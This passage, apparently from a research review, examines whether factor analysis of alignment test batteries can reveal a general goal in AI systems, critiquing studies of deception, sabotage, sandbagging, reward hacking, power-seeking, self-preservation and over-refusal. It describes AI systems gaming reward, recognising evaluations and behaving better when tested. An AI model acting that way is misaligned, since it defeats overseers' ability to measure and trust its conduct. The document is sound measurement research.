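Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all relied on larger systems and more data, which improved every ability together. They then began to specialize, for example by building systems that reason at length before answering. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The last figure is based on four systems, and random scores for seven systems reach 64 percent one time in twenty. The shuffled scores show that the general factor was real in the two middle periods, but not that it was stronger in one than in the other.

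The choice of tests matters at least as much as the period. Across all periods, the first component explained 93 percent of the variance with four benchmarks and 90 percent with five. Adding a sixth, a harder test of general knowledge, reduced the share to 62 percent, although only nine systems had been tested on all six. The coding benchmark's weight in the component fell to 0.20, while the knowledge-heavy benchmarks had weights of 0.44 to 0.47, so the "general" factor had become mostly a measure of knowledge and reasoning.

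After removing the first component, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign that systems trade abilities off against each other. But removing the component would produce negative correlations even without such trade-offs. When all the tests have nearly equal weights, as they did here, each system's remaining scores must add up to about zero, so a system that is above average on some tests has to be below average on others. With five tests, the average correlation is then about −1/4, almost exactly what Krakauer found. A laboratory that did the same with its conduct tests might conclude that systems trade honesty off against accepting oversight, when the pattern is only a result of the arithmetic.

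### What a capability factor means for a goal hypothesis

A strong general factor in AI scores can reflect capability rather than a goal. The factor that Ilić and Gignac found would meet any numerical standard for dominance that a laboratory might set for a goal, but the tests behind it cover arithmetic, history and choosing the most sensible end to a sentence. Ilić and Gignac call it "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only what the systems have learned from their training data.

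A general factor in conduct tests could also come from differences in capability, because more capable systems may do better on tests meant to measure alignment. Before interpreting such a factor as a goal, a laboratory should at least correlate it with each system's size, release date and score on separate ability tests. Developers often don't publish the size of their systems, so ability scores will usually be the most practical measure.

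## Common factors in tests of alignment behavior

Five studies published in 2026 looked for common factors in tests of AI behavior, but none fitted a bifactor model. Their results range from one dominant dimension to three separate ones. Two studies applied principal component analysis to AI systems as released, and a third applied factor analysis to safety benchmarks. The other two deliberately altered AI systems and recorded which kinds of behavior changed together.

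### One component across 37 behaviors

Petrova and Burden found the strongest common component among released systems. They tested 24 systems from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They measured 37 behaviors under six headings: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility and scheming. In one scenario, a user asks for help with the financial projections of a business that loses $90 on every customer. If the system objects, the user mentions Uber's early losses, then a previous fundraising success. The system does well if it sticks to its assessment. Claude Opus 4.5 graded all the responses.

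Of the 666 correlations between behaviors, 95.3 percent were positive, and the average was 0.54. The first principal component captured 60.2 percent of the variance and the second only 7.8 percent. Cronbach's alpha was 0.978. In parallel analysis, the first component had a variance of 22.28, compared with a 95th percentile of 5.34 in random data. Petrova and Burden argue that the structure looks robust because so many indicators agree.

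These indicators are not independent, however, because the average correlation nearly determines the others. The first component must vary at least as much as a sum of the scores with equal weights, whose variance (when the squared weights add up to 1) is

1 + (37 − 1) × 0.54 = 20.44

Given the average correlation of 0.54, the first eigenvalue must be at least 20.44, which is 55 percent of the total variance across the 37 behaviors. The observed share is 60.2 percent, only 5 points higher. The minimum of 20.44 is also almost four times the random threshold. The usual formula for alpha gives 37 × 0.54 / 20.44 = 0.978, which matches the reported value. The study's one main finding is therefore that behaviors correlate at 0.54 on average.

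That finding is not due to chance, but the component adds little to it. The published loadings imply that the component correlates at about 0.997 with the plain average of the 37 standardized scores, so ranking systems by the "general alignment factor" is nearly the same as ranking them by their average.

The loadings also depend on how difficult the tests were.

| Behavior | Loading on first component | Average score (1 to 5) |
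|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 0.96 | 2.96 |
| Long-horizon sabotage | 0.93 | 3.12 |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 3.07 |
| Privacy protection | 0.81 | 2.56 |
| Harmful content | 0.66 | 4.65 |
| Self-preferential bias | 0.50 | 4.58 |
| Corrigibility | 0.47 | 4.60 |
| Evaluation awareness | 0.37 | 4.83 |
| Sandbagging | 0.23 | 4.83 |

Nearly every system scored close to 5 on the last few behaviors. When systems barely differ on a test, random error makes up a larger share of the variance and the loading falls. The low loading for sandbagging is therefore weak evidence that it is a separate trait. High scores don't explain every low loading, though. Resistance to prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the beginning of the system's reply, averaged 3.17 but loaded only 0.49.

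Self-preservation was the only behavior with a negative loading, −0.11. Petrova and Burden take this to mean that better-aligned systems are less self-preserving, but their rubric gives a system a 5 for supporting a kill switch that can shut it down, so a negative loading would mean that systems with better overall scores support it slightly less. The data don't reliably support either reading, because with 24 systems a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be distinguishable from zero. But a hypothesis about gaining influence predicts that acceptance of shutdown will vary with the rest of a system's conduct, and it did not vary that way in this sample.

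The systems' scores also differ mainly by developer. The five highest-scoring systems all come from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the three lowest all come from Mistral. About 85 percent of the variance in the published overall scores lies between developers, compared with about 35 percent for random scores grouped the same way. Differences this large could produce the kind of false general factor that Strauss and Preacher simulated. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that their factor could arise because developers apply similar training across many objectives. They published the score for each scenario, so other researchers could subtract each developer's average and see how much of the 0.54 remains.

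### A much weaker pattern within one company

The common pattern is much weaker in Jagadeesh and colleagues' table, where all 13 systems come from OpenAI. They range from o3 to GPT-5.5 and include small and coding-specialized versions. The 33 evaluations came from many research groups and covered moral reasoning, deception, sycophancy, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), factual accuracy and health advice.

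The average correlation between evaluations was 0.107, which is small but well outside the range of −0.019 to 0.029 obtained by shuffling the scores among systems. A battery with this average correlation would still have an alpha of 0.80, which many psychologists would consider good.

The first component's share, 28.2 percent, was also above the range for shuffled scores. The average correlation guarantees a share of only 13 percent, so most of the component's size has another source. It may come from clusters of related evaluations, such as two strongly correlated tests of whether a system admits that it lacks information. It may also come from evaluations that correlate negatively with each other. Reversing a test's scoring changes the average correlation but not the first component's share, because only the sign of the test's weight changes. A goal hypothesis predicts the direction of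 every correlation, so the average of 0.107 is more relevant than the first component's share.

EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks are both meant to measure reward hacking, but their scores were not strongly correlated across the 13 systems.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked whether the component could predict evaluations that had played no part in calculating it:

1. They left out one evaluation and computed the first component from the other 32.
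2. They gave each system a score on that component.
3. They correlated these scores with the systems' results on the evaluation they had left out.
4. They repeated this for all 33 evaluations and averaged the correlations.

The average was 0.288, while shuffled scores gave between −0.098 and 0.097. The result shows that the pattern extends beyond any single evaluation. It isn't separate evidence for a general factor, however, because the average correlation again predicts it. An equally weighted sum of 32 evaluations that correlate at 0.107 with one another should correlate with another such evaluation at

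32 × 0.107 / √(32 × (1 + 31 × 0.107)) = 0.29

This would be true whether the correlations came from one factor or from several related traits.

One explanation for the gap between the average correlations of 0.54 and 0.107 is that OpenAI's systems are too similar. If both batteries measured the same factor equally well, the factor's variance among OpenAI's systems would have to be about a tenth of its variance among the 24 systems from nine developers to produce this gap. This is plausible for closely related systems from one company. But the tests and graders also differed, and separating these explanations would require running one battery on both sets of systems.

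### Removing capability

Petrova and Burden correlated their first component with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a summary of capability benchmarks, for the 19 systems with scores on both. The correlation was 0.72, so capability accounts for about 52 percent of the variance in the component. With only 19 systems, the 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from about 0.40 to 0.89, which corresponds to 16 to 78 percent of the variance.

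Petrova and Burden did not repeat their component analysis with capability removed, but a rough calculation is possible. The correlation between tests 1 and 2 that remains after removing capability, C, is the partial correlation:

(r₁₂ − r₁C × r₂C) / √((1 − r₁C²)(1 − r₂C²))

For example, if honesty and oversight tests correlate at 0.40, and each correlates at 0.50 with capability, the correlation left after removing capability is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20. If all 37 behaviors correlated equally with one another, and capability affected them only through the general component, removing capability would reduce the average correlation from 0.54 to about 0.36 and the minimum first-component share from 55 to about 38 percent. If the capability correlation were at either end of its interval instead of 0.72, the average would be as low as 0.20 or as high as 0.50. A common component would remain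 across this range, but its size is very uncertain.

Jagadeesh and colleagues removed capability directly. They averaged each system's standardized scores on three benchmarks of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software engineering. They then fitted a straight line predicting each alignment evaluation from this average, and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. These are the results:

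| Measure | Original scores | Capability removed | Range for shuffled scores (capability removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation | 0.107 | 0.063 | −0.020 to 0.029 |
| Average correlation with left-out evaluations | 0.288 | 0.165 | −0.097 to 0.101 |
| First-component share | 28.2% | 28.8% | 15.3% to 20.8% |

Removing capability reduced both the average correlation and the prediction of left-out evaluations by about 40 percent, but it didn't reduce the first-component share. The scores had less tendency to rise together, while the clusters and opposing evaluations remained. Someone who looked only at the share would wrongly conclude that capability didn't affect the result.

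Controlling for capability can err in both directions. If the benchmarks measure capability imperfectly, some of its effect remains. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.36 only because each correlates at 0.60 with capability, and the available benchmark correlates at 0.80 with true capability. The partial correlation after controlling for the benchmark would be 0.17 instead of zero.

The correction can also remove too much. OpenAI's newer systems are more capable and also score higher on the company's tests of beneficial traits, such as truthfulness and corrigibility. If OpenAI had improved a general disposition from one generation to the next, that disposition would correlate with capability, and correcting for capability would remove part of it. A laboratory should therefore report its results both with and without the correction.

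Capability doesn't always raise alignment scores either. Jagadeesh and colleagues note that a reward-hacking test may penalize systems skilled enough to exploit a loophole. A system too weak to find the loophole would appear honest. In a battery that mixes such tests with tests of factual knowledge, capability raises some scores and lowers others, so removing its effect could increase the average correlation between tests.

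### Refusal pulls scores in opposite directions

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had enough systems to compare factor models and rejected a single-factor model. They gave 192 systems eight publicly available safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total. They looked for common factors in the 134 systems that had a valid score on every retained question.

Their method had two stages. They first fitted a separate model from item response theory to each benchmark. This family of statistical methods estimates a test-taker's ability and the difficulty of each question together. The probability that a system gives the response the benchmark rewards is

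1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates systems above and below that difficulty. Because θ has no upper or lower limit, it doesn't level off as a percentage does when a system gets almost everything right. In the second stage, they ran a factor analysis on the table of 134 systems by eight abilities, allowing the factors to correlate.

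| Number of factors | Variance explained | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47% | RMSEA = 0.32 |
| Two | 69% | CFI = 0.88 |
| Three | 77% | CFI = 0.97 |

An RMSEA of 0.32 is more than five times the usual cutoff of 0.06. With 134 systems and 20 degrees of freedom, it implies a chi-square of about 290, whereas a correct model would give about 20. Sampling error cannot explain the gap. RMSEA stayed above the cutoff with every number of factors tried, so even the three-factor model leaves some of the correlation between tests unexplained.

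A second analysis skipped the first stage and fitted all the questions at once, using some systems to estimate the factors and others to test them. Two dimensions predicted the held-out systems far better than one, three did somewhat better than two, and a fourth added little. The two-dimensional model had the best BIC. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are therefore confident that there are at least two dimensions, and less sure about the third.

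The first factor, labeled refusal strictness, has HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a benchmark of harmful requests in literary styles, which all reward refusing, at one end. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests, loads on the other end. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other and between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard. The second factor, truthfulness, comes from TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, and the third, contextual harm, comes from AdvBench and Health-ORSC.

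ECV could be misleading here. The single factor explains 47 percent of the variance and three factors explain 77 percent, a ratio of 0.61. If this ratio approximated ECV, the factor would pass the weakest standard for dominance. But the factor mainly measures how readily a system refuses, which counts as good conduct on some benchmarks and bad on others.

### Trying a second-order factor

Since the three factors can correlate, a general factor could in principle lie behind them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give two of the three correlations: 0.01 between refusal strictness and truthfulness, and 0.65 between refusal strictness and contextual harm. Let x be the third, between truthfulness and contextual harm. The formula for second-order loadings gives

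refusal strictness: γ² = 0.01 × 0.65 / x

contextual harm: γ² = 0.65 × x / 0.01

truthfulness: γ² = 0.01 × x / 0.65

None of these can exceed 1, so the first equation requires x to be at least 0.0065 and the second requires it to be at most 0.0154. Outside this range, no proper second-order factor exists. Even inside it, the factor wouldn't be general. If x were 0.01, the factor's loadings would be 0.81 on refusal strictness, 0.81 on contextual harm and 0.01 on truthfulness. It could explain why the two kinds of refusal go together, but it would be almost unrelated to truthfulness.

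The three factors also line up with how the benchmarks are scored, so they may partly reflect differences in scoring. Language models graded all four benchmarks on the refusal factor, and simple text matching scored both benchmarks on the contextual-harm factor. The third factor pairs Do-Not-Answer, scored by a classifier, with TruthfulQA, scored by an automatic measure of similarity to reference answers. This pairing is unexpected because Do-Not-Answer was designed to test refusal of harmful requests. Some of the contextual-harm factor could be a tendency to use phrases that text matching recognizes as refusals. Separating the two explanations would require scoring the same responses in several ways.

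Scoring can't explain the conflict between refusal and over-refusal, because language models graded the benchmarks for both. Petrova and Burden's list of 37 behaviors doesn't include over-refusal, and adding several tests of it might have weakened the common component they found.

### Changing a system and seeing what else moves

Correlations among released systems can't show whether changing one kind of behavior changes the others. Three of the studies tested this by training or prompting systems.

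Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5 percent of a system's usual reinforcement-learning data with conversations in which it was rewarded for beneficial traits. The altered system did better than one with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 evaluations not used in its training, by 9.1 percentage points on average. When all the new conversations were about health, it still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of reward hacking in code.

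These gains depended on the reward. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, none of the ten evaluations they compared improved significantly. The altered system also refused more often on alignment evaluations, 23.9 percent of the time against 13.2 percent for the comparison system. This could account for some of the gain, but not all of it, because the altered system still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations on questions that neither system refused.

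Training a system on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can also make it misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight openly available systems on 13 such datasets, producing 104 altered systems. They measured eight kinds of misbehavior before and after: hallucination, sycophancy, deception, discrimination, abusive content, dangerous content, anti-human sentiment, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They expressed each change as a share of the largest possible increase. If a system misbehaved 20 percent of the time before training and 60 percent afterward, its shift was (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.50.

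They then subtracted each dataset's average shifts, so that differences between datasets couldn't create correlations, and ran a principal component analysis on the remaining 104 rows. The first component captured 77.5 percent of the variance and loaded positively on all eight behaviors. The second captured 9.8 percent and was mostly deception, and the third captured 4.1 percent and was mostly CBRN help. They also calculated the effective number of dimensions, which is 1 divided by the sum of the components' squared shares of the variance. It would be 1 if all the behaviors moved together and 8 if they were unrelated and varied equally. It was 1.63 for the real data and 7.38 for shuffled data.

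Subtracting each dataset's average did not remove the large differences between the eight original systems. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B but 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their training method, which adjusts only part of a system, may have had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual architecture. Training on hallucinated answers didn't increase hallucination in Qwen3.8-27B, and increased it by only 0.01 in Gemma-4-31B.

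The first component therefore partly measures how strongly the training affected each system. A dataset that barely affects a system produces near-zero shifts in all eight behaviors, and one that affects it strongly produces large shifts, so the behaviors correlate positively with each other. Subtracting each original system's average as well would show whether the behaviors still move together within one system.

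Deception may look separate partly because it is hard to grade, and grading error would lower a behavior's correlation with the rest. Two language models graded every response, and the researchers compared their grades with a person's labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two graders' kappas were 0.44 and 0.36 for deception, both 0.30 for CBRN help, and at least 0.51 for the other six behaviors. Each kappa comes from only 14 to 32 responses.

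A component that explains 77.5 percent of the variance can still leave out differences between behaviors that a developer would want to know about. Many researchers summarize emergent misalignment with a single rate, based on answers to eight general questions. When two altered systems had identical rates, their largest gap on any one behavior was typically 0.28, about four times the gap from measurement noise. Most of the large gaps were in deception.

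For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues controlled for capability by training a second version of each system on matched data with good responses. The average shift was −0.02 for these versions and 0.23 for the versions trained on bad responses, and the two groups differed in capability by only 1.5 percentage points. Unlike a regression, this comparison doesn't depend on how accurately benchmarks measure capability.

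### Three clusters of traits

In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) raised one trait at a time and measured how much the others changed. They tested 24 traits, including power-seeking, honesty, agreeableness and risk-taking, in three systems. To raise a trait, they instructed the system to show it, gave it eight examples, fine-tuned it on 50 examples, or trained it with rewards. The other traits changed by about a quarter as much as the target trait.

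For the factor analysis, they kept the 19 traits closest to concepts in human psychology. Each original system had between 73 and 89 successfully altered versions, which served as the rows of its table. Three factors accounted for about half of the variance:

- narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy, with weaker loadings for claiming to be sentient and acquiring resources;
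- agreeableness and care for users and animals, with negative loadings for punitiveness and spitefulness;
- honesty and humility, cooperation, and rule-based ethics.

The researchers ran the analysis separately for each original system and compared each factor's loadings with the average of the other two systems. The similarity was at least 0.92 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match; with shuffled data, it exceeded 0.58 only 5 percent of the time. This is stronger replication than in the other four studies, but two of the three systems are versions of the same one, and all three received the same training data.

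Power-seeking and honesty belong to different factors in these results. Training a system to be more power-seeking changed its honesty and humility by only −0.04, on a scale where typical variation between questions and versions is about 1. Self-preservation had no substantial loading on any factor, and it was also the exception in Petrova and Burden's data. A single goal of gaining influence should have linked power-seeking, honesty and self-preservation.

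The analysis could not have revealed a general factor, though. Hunter and colleagues used varimax rotation, which keeps factors uncorrelated and favors solutions in which each trait loads strongly on few factors, so it can split a general factor among several narrower ones. They also subtracted the average effect of each method of raising traits, which removed any change common to every use of that method.

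That average effect was large for fine-tuning. Whatever trait the researchers targeted, fine-tuned versions of one system tended to show less care for users, refuse fewer harmful requests and claim more often to be sentient. Across all the traits, this drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the system and an earlier version from before its assistant training. A researcher who compared many fine-tuned systems without removing this drift could find a general factor that reflected the partial loss of assistant training.

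### Why the answers differ

| Study | Systems compared | Tests | Average correlation | Variance explained by largest component or factor | Number of dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrova and Burden | 24, from nine developers | 37 | 0.54 | 60% | 1 |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | 13, from one developer | 33 | 0.11 | 28% | Not decided |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 134, from many developers | 8 | 0.10 | 47% | 3 |
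| Domingues and colleagues | 104 altered versions of eight systems | 8 | 0.74 at most | 78% | 1.6 (effective) |
| Hunter and colleagues | 73 to 89 altered versions of each of three systems | 19 | Not reported | Not reported | 3 |

The percentages in the fifth column aren't directly comparable because they depend on the number of tests. The average correlation for the Domingues study is the highest value possible with eight tests and a share of 77.5 percent.

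The largest common components appear in tables whose rows differed greatly in something other than a goal. The rows in Petrova and Burden's table differed in developer, and those in Domingues and colleagues' table differed in how strongly the training affected each system. Hunter and colleagues deliberately raised a different trait in each version, which makes several factors more likely.

Which tests are used and how they are scored also matter. The eight safety benchmarks have a low average correlation largely because one of them rewards the opposite of what three others reward. Domingues and colleagues, by contrast, counted only harmful or false responses, so a system couldn't do badly on their tests by being too cautious.

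Using the same grader for every test can also raise correlations. When a grader's overall impression affects every score, a system with a pleasant style may do well on both honesty and corrigibility. Petrova and Burden's grader gave scores that had a correlation of 0.84 with people's scores, but it rarely agreed with people about which faults a response had. Petrova and Burden had systems from two other companies regrade about 450 responses and found almost no favoritism toward Claude systems. They didn't check whether the correlations between behaviors would be the same with another grader. OpenAI's evaluations used many graders and formats, which would tend to lower the correlations between the evaluations.

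A common factor could also arise if some systems recognize tests more often than others and behave better when they do, because their scores could then rise together across a whole battery. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told some systems that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. When this instruction applied to every question, ability on HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69. For a question with a = 1, this would raise a system's probability of passing from 50 to 84 percent.

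Finally, analyses of small tables tend to find fewer factors. When Hunter and colleagues ran parallel analysis on all their altered versions, it supported three factors for two of the systems and four for the third. When they used only the 14 to 18 versions in which fine-tuning had raised a trait, it supported one or two. In Petrova and Burden's data, random scores for 24 systems produced a component with up to 14 percent of the variance, so the analysis could easily have missed a real second factor of moderate size.

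### Why these figures cannot replace ECV or omega-hierarchical

None of the five studies reports ECV or omega-hierarchical, and most of their tables couldn't support a reliable estimate. Two of the tables have more tests than systems. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' table, two of the three groups contain only two benchmarks each, which is too few for a bifactor model. Domingues and colleagues' table has only one score for each kind of misbehavior. Hunter and colleagues' table has enough rows and traits to fit a bifactor model, but it has only three groups of traits, and a test for a general factor generally needs at least four.

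Petrova and Burden's figures rule out the possibility that their six headings are unrelated traits. Of the 666 pairs of behaviors, 107 share a heading and 559 do not. Even if every pair that shares a heading correlated perfectly, the other pairs would need an average correlation of 0.45 to produce the overall average of 0.54.

The same figures say little about how dominant a general factor is. Consider two imaginary batteries of 37 behaviors under the same six headings:

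| | Battery 1 | Battery 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation within a heading | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Correlation between headings | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Average correlation | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Alpha | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| First-component share | 55% | 55% |
| ECV | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Omega-hierarchical | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Battery 1 has a single factor. Battery 2 has a general factor and six group factors. Six traits that correlate at 0.61 would produce exactly Battery 2's correlations. The average correlation, alpha and the first-component share are not enough to tell the two batteries apart.

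Putting Petrova and Burden's 37 published loadings into the omega-hierarchical formula doesn't help either. The result is 0.99, which is higher than the true value in either imaginary battery and in line with the overestimates in Zinbarg and colleagues' simulations. A better estimate would start from the published scenario scores. A researcher could combine the behaviors into three scores under each heading, giving 18 tests for 24 systems, and fit the correlated-factors and higher-order models. With so few systems the estimates would be rough, and any comparison would also have to allow for differences between developers.

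## From a dominant factor to a goal

Suppose better data removed these problems, and a laboratory with several hundred systems found a general factor with an ECV of 0.80 and clear loadings on every test. The laboratory would still have to show that the factor is a goal, because a factor can appear when no system has a goal. Systems can also share a goal without producing a factor.

### A goal without a factor

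If every system in the table pursued influence equally strongly, the goal would shift every column's average but produce no correlations, because standardizing the scores subtracts those averages.

Small differences between systems have nearly the same effect. If the variance of G in the nine-test example fell to a tenth of its value, ECV would drop from 0.52 to 0.11 and omega-hierarchical from 0.69 to 0.20.

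This limitation matters to anyone worried about instrumental convergence, which predicts that many different systems will develop the same intermediate goals. The more widely systems share a goal, the harder it is to detect with factor analysis. Among the 24 systems that Petrova and Burden tested, average scores for corrigibility spanned only 0.80 points on the five-point scale, compared with 2.46 for non-manipulation. The correlations therefore provide little evidence about what makes nearly all of those systems accept oversight.

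A laboratory can instead look for a shared goal in average behavior. It could write two versions of each resource test, one in which the extra computing power would be useful later and one in which it would expire within the hour. If every system takes the power in 40 percent of runs of the first version and 5 percent of runs of the second, all of them are responding to whether the power will be useful later, even though they don't differ from each other.

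### A factor without a goal

Now suppose that the nine tests are unrelated, and that half the systems have gone through a training recipe that raises every score by d standard deviations (measured among systems with the same training). Any two tests then correlate at

r = d² / (d² + 4)

A gain of one standard deviation produces a correlation of 0.20, and a gain of two produces 0.50. Petrova and Burden's average correlation of 0.54 would require a gain of about 2.2 standard deviations.

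Developers train many behaviors together. Jagadeesh and colleagues wrote conversations around fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to redirection, and used all the conversations in one training run. If a company gave some systems more of this data than others, its systems would differ along a general factor caused only by the amount of data.

Their health-only experiment complicates this explanation, because training the system to behave well in health conversations also reduced reward hacking in code. The two behaviors must therefore share a cause inside the system. That cause could be a goal, but it could also be a general habit of checking claims and admitting problems, which would carry over from medicine to code just as well.

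### Rival readings and method factors

Besides shared training, a general factor could reflect how systems present themselves when someone is evaluating them, how readily they refuse, or the habits of the AI judge that graded them. These three act through the way a test is built or scored, so a laboratory can sometimes separate them from G by giving the bifactor model extra factors:

xᵢ = aᵢG + bᵢS + cᵢM + uᵢ

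Here M is a method factor, shared by all the tests that use the same judge or format. Psychologists call a battery that measures several traits by several methods a multitrait-multimethod design. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, splitting observed behavior into parts due to the trait, the method and error.

A judge's strictness is harmless here if it applies equally to every system, because it only lowers the column averages. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 language models graded 977 Brazilian practice essays, and their strictness differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. A laboratory that used the same judge throughout could ignore these differences, but replacing a judge with a newer version shifted scores by up to 133 points. If a laboratory graded its older systems with one version and its newer systems with the next,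 all nine scores would shift together, as they would with a different training recipe.

Halo, the effect of a judge's overall impression on every separate score, distorts the results more. Suppose that 0.16 of each test's variance, which the nine-test example counted as unique, comes from one judge's liking for a certain writing style. Every correlation rises by 0.16. A bifactor model without a judge factor assigns the increase to G, so ECV rises from 0.52 to 0.60 and omega-hierarchical from 0.69 to 0.79. The battery would then reach the published benchmarks of 0.60 and 0.70 because of the judge's stylistic preference.

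The remedy is to have two judges grade every response. If judge A's honesty scores correlate at 0.56 with its own oversight scores but only at 0.40 with judge B's oversight scores, the difference of 0.16 comes from the judge. Both correlations use the same systems and responses, so much of the sampling error cancels in the difference. Sunkavalli found that asking the judge for each score in a separate call halved the halo, but found no credible evidence that AI judges show more halo than trained people.

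Adding a second AI judge doesn't correct for habits that AI judges share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) gave 25 systems a questionnaire about typical chatbot behavior and collected 2,500 open-ended responses from them, which 151 people and three AI judges rated. On responsiveness (roughly, how well a system adapts to the user), the systems' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. The AI judges' ratings correlated with people's at 0.59.

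These three numbers allow a simple test for a single common factor. Suppose self-descriptions, AI judges' ratings and people's ratings load on it at a, b and c, none of them negative. The correlation between self-descriptions and people's ratings should then be ac, which is at least as large as the product of the other two correlations, ab × bc = ab²c, because b² is at most 1. That product is 0.53 × 0.59 = 0.31, but the observed correlation was 0.18, which suggests that AI judges and AI self-descriptions share something that people's ratings lack. With 25 systems, the shortfall could also be due to chance. A careful laboratory would make at least one of its judges a person, or use a record that needs no judgment, such as whether money left an account.

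A system that refuses often can look well behaved on many tests at once. Suppose a system refuses half of all prompts and gives a bad response to 40 percent of the rest. Its rate of misbehavior is 20 percent over all prompts but 40 percent over the prompts it answered. Domingues and colleagues use the first rate for behaviors where refusing is a good outcome, such as help with weapons, and the second for those where a refusal leaves nothing to check, such as hallucination. They report the refusal rate separately.

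In a bifactor model, refusal can have its own factor if the battery includes tests that reward answering harmless requests, as the set of eight safety benchmarks did. If all the tests reward refusing, the scores don't distinguish a cautious system from a well-intentioned one.

**Self-presentation.** Some systems may shape their answers to impress an evaluator more than others do. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) gave nine systems the same personality questionnaire twice, once told to answer honestly and once told to make the best possible impression. When the systems rated statements one at a time, the instruction to impress moved all five personality traits in the flattering direction in every system, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. When they chose between two equally flattering statements, only 4 of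 the 45 shifts were significant. The systems were playing invented people with known personalities, and the paired format still recovered those personalities reasonably well.

A laboratory could therefore test each kind of conduct in two formats, an obvious test and one that resembles ordinary work or offers equally flattering options, and add a factor for the obvious tests. This works only if the systems don't recognize the disguised tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a system reasons in its chain of thought about how it will be graded or rewarded. Counting such passages helps check the disguise, but it misses systems that recognize a test without writing that they do. In that case self-presentation affects all nine scores, and its effect becomes part of G in the factor model.

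Method factors are worth adding even when nobody suspects a particular judge or format. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) studied language models that play users with assigned personalities and compared scores for the same traits from different methods. The results differed by trait, which averaging over traits would have hidden. Respectfulness passed every check that agreement between scores came from the trait and not the method, but creative imagination passed one of these checks in only 33 percent of comparisons and another in only 18 percent.

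**Shared training.** A method factor cannot remove the effect of shared training, because a training recipe is a property of the systems, not the tests. Subtracting each developer's average helps when recipes differ between companies, but not when one company changes its recipe between versions. Contreras refitted the questionnaire's five factors 17 times, leaving out one developer each time. The factors mostly survived, but verbosity changed substantially without OpenAI's four systems. This check can show that a factor depends on one company, but a factor that survives it could still come from a recipe that many companies use.

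### Two goals and nine tests

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) uses a modest definition of a goal, under which a system has a goal if attributing it helps predict the system's behavior. This definition doesn't require looking inside the system. But saying that a system scores badly on everything doesn't attribute a goal to it. Attributing a goal should let us predict which tests the system will do badly on, and which it will do well on because good conduct serves the goal.

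Suppose the laboratory is considering two hypotheses, that G is the strength of a goal of winning people's approval or that G is the strength of a goal of acquiring resources. Before testing, it writes down the loadings that each hypothesis predicts. Higher scores mean better conduct on every test, so a negative loading means that the goal makes conduct worse.

| Test | Approval-seeking | Resource acquisition |
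|---|---|---|
| Honesty 1: tells a user that a cherished plan is bad | −0.6 | 0 |
| Honesty 2: admits a failure that would cost it praise and budget | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Honesty 3: describes its skills accurately to someone who may give it a bigger role | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Oversight 1: accepts correction from a supervisor who is watching | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Oversight 2: stays within its permissions when nobody will check | 0 | −0.5 |
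| Oversight 3: hands back an account when its supervisor asks | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Resources 1: leaves spare computing power alone when a reviewer reads the logs | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| Resources 2: leaves it alone when nobody reads them | 0 | −0.6 |
| Resources 3: turns down access that a user urges it to accept | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The sizes are guesses, and another laboratory might defend different ones. The signs are easier to argue for.

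Honesty 2, honesty 3 and resources 3 have the same predicted loadings under both hypotheses, so any two of them should correlate at 0.25 whichever is true. A battery made up of such tests could have a clear general factor and still fit both hypotheses equally well, however many systems the laboratory tested. Honesty 2 and oversight 1 should correlate at −0.25 if the general factor is approval-seeking and at +0.25 if it is resource acquisition, and about 33 systems are enough to tell these apart four times out of five. Honesty 2 and oversight 2 should correlate at 0 under one hypothesis and 0.25 under the other, and telling these apart takes about 120 systems.

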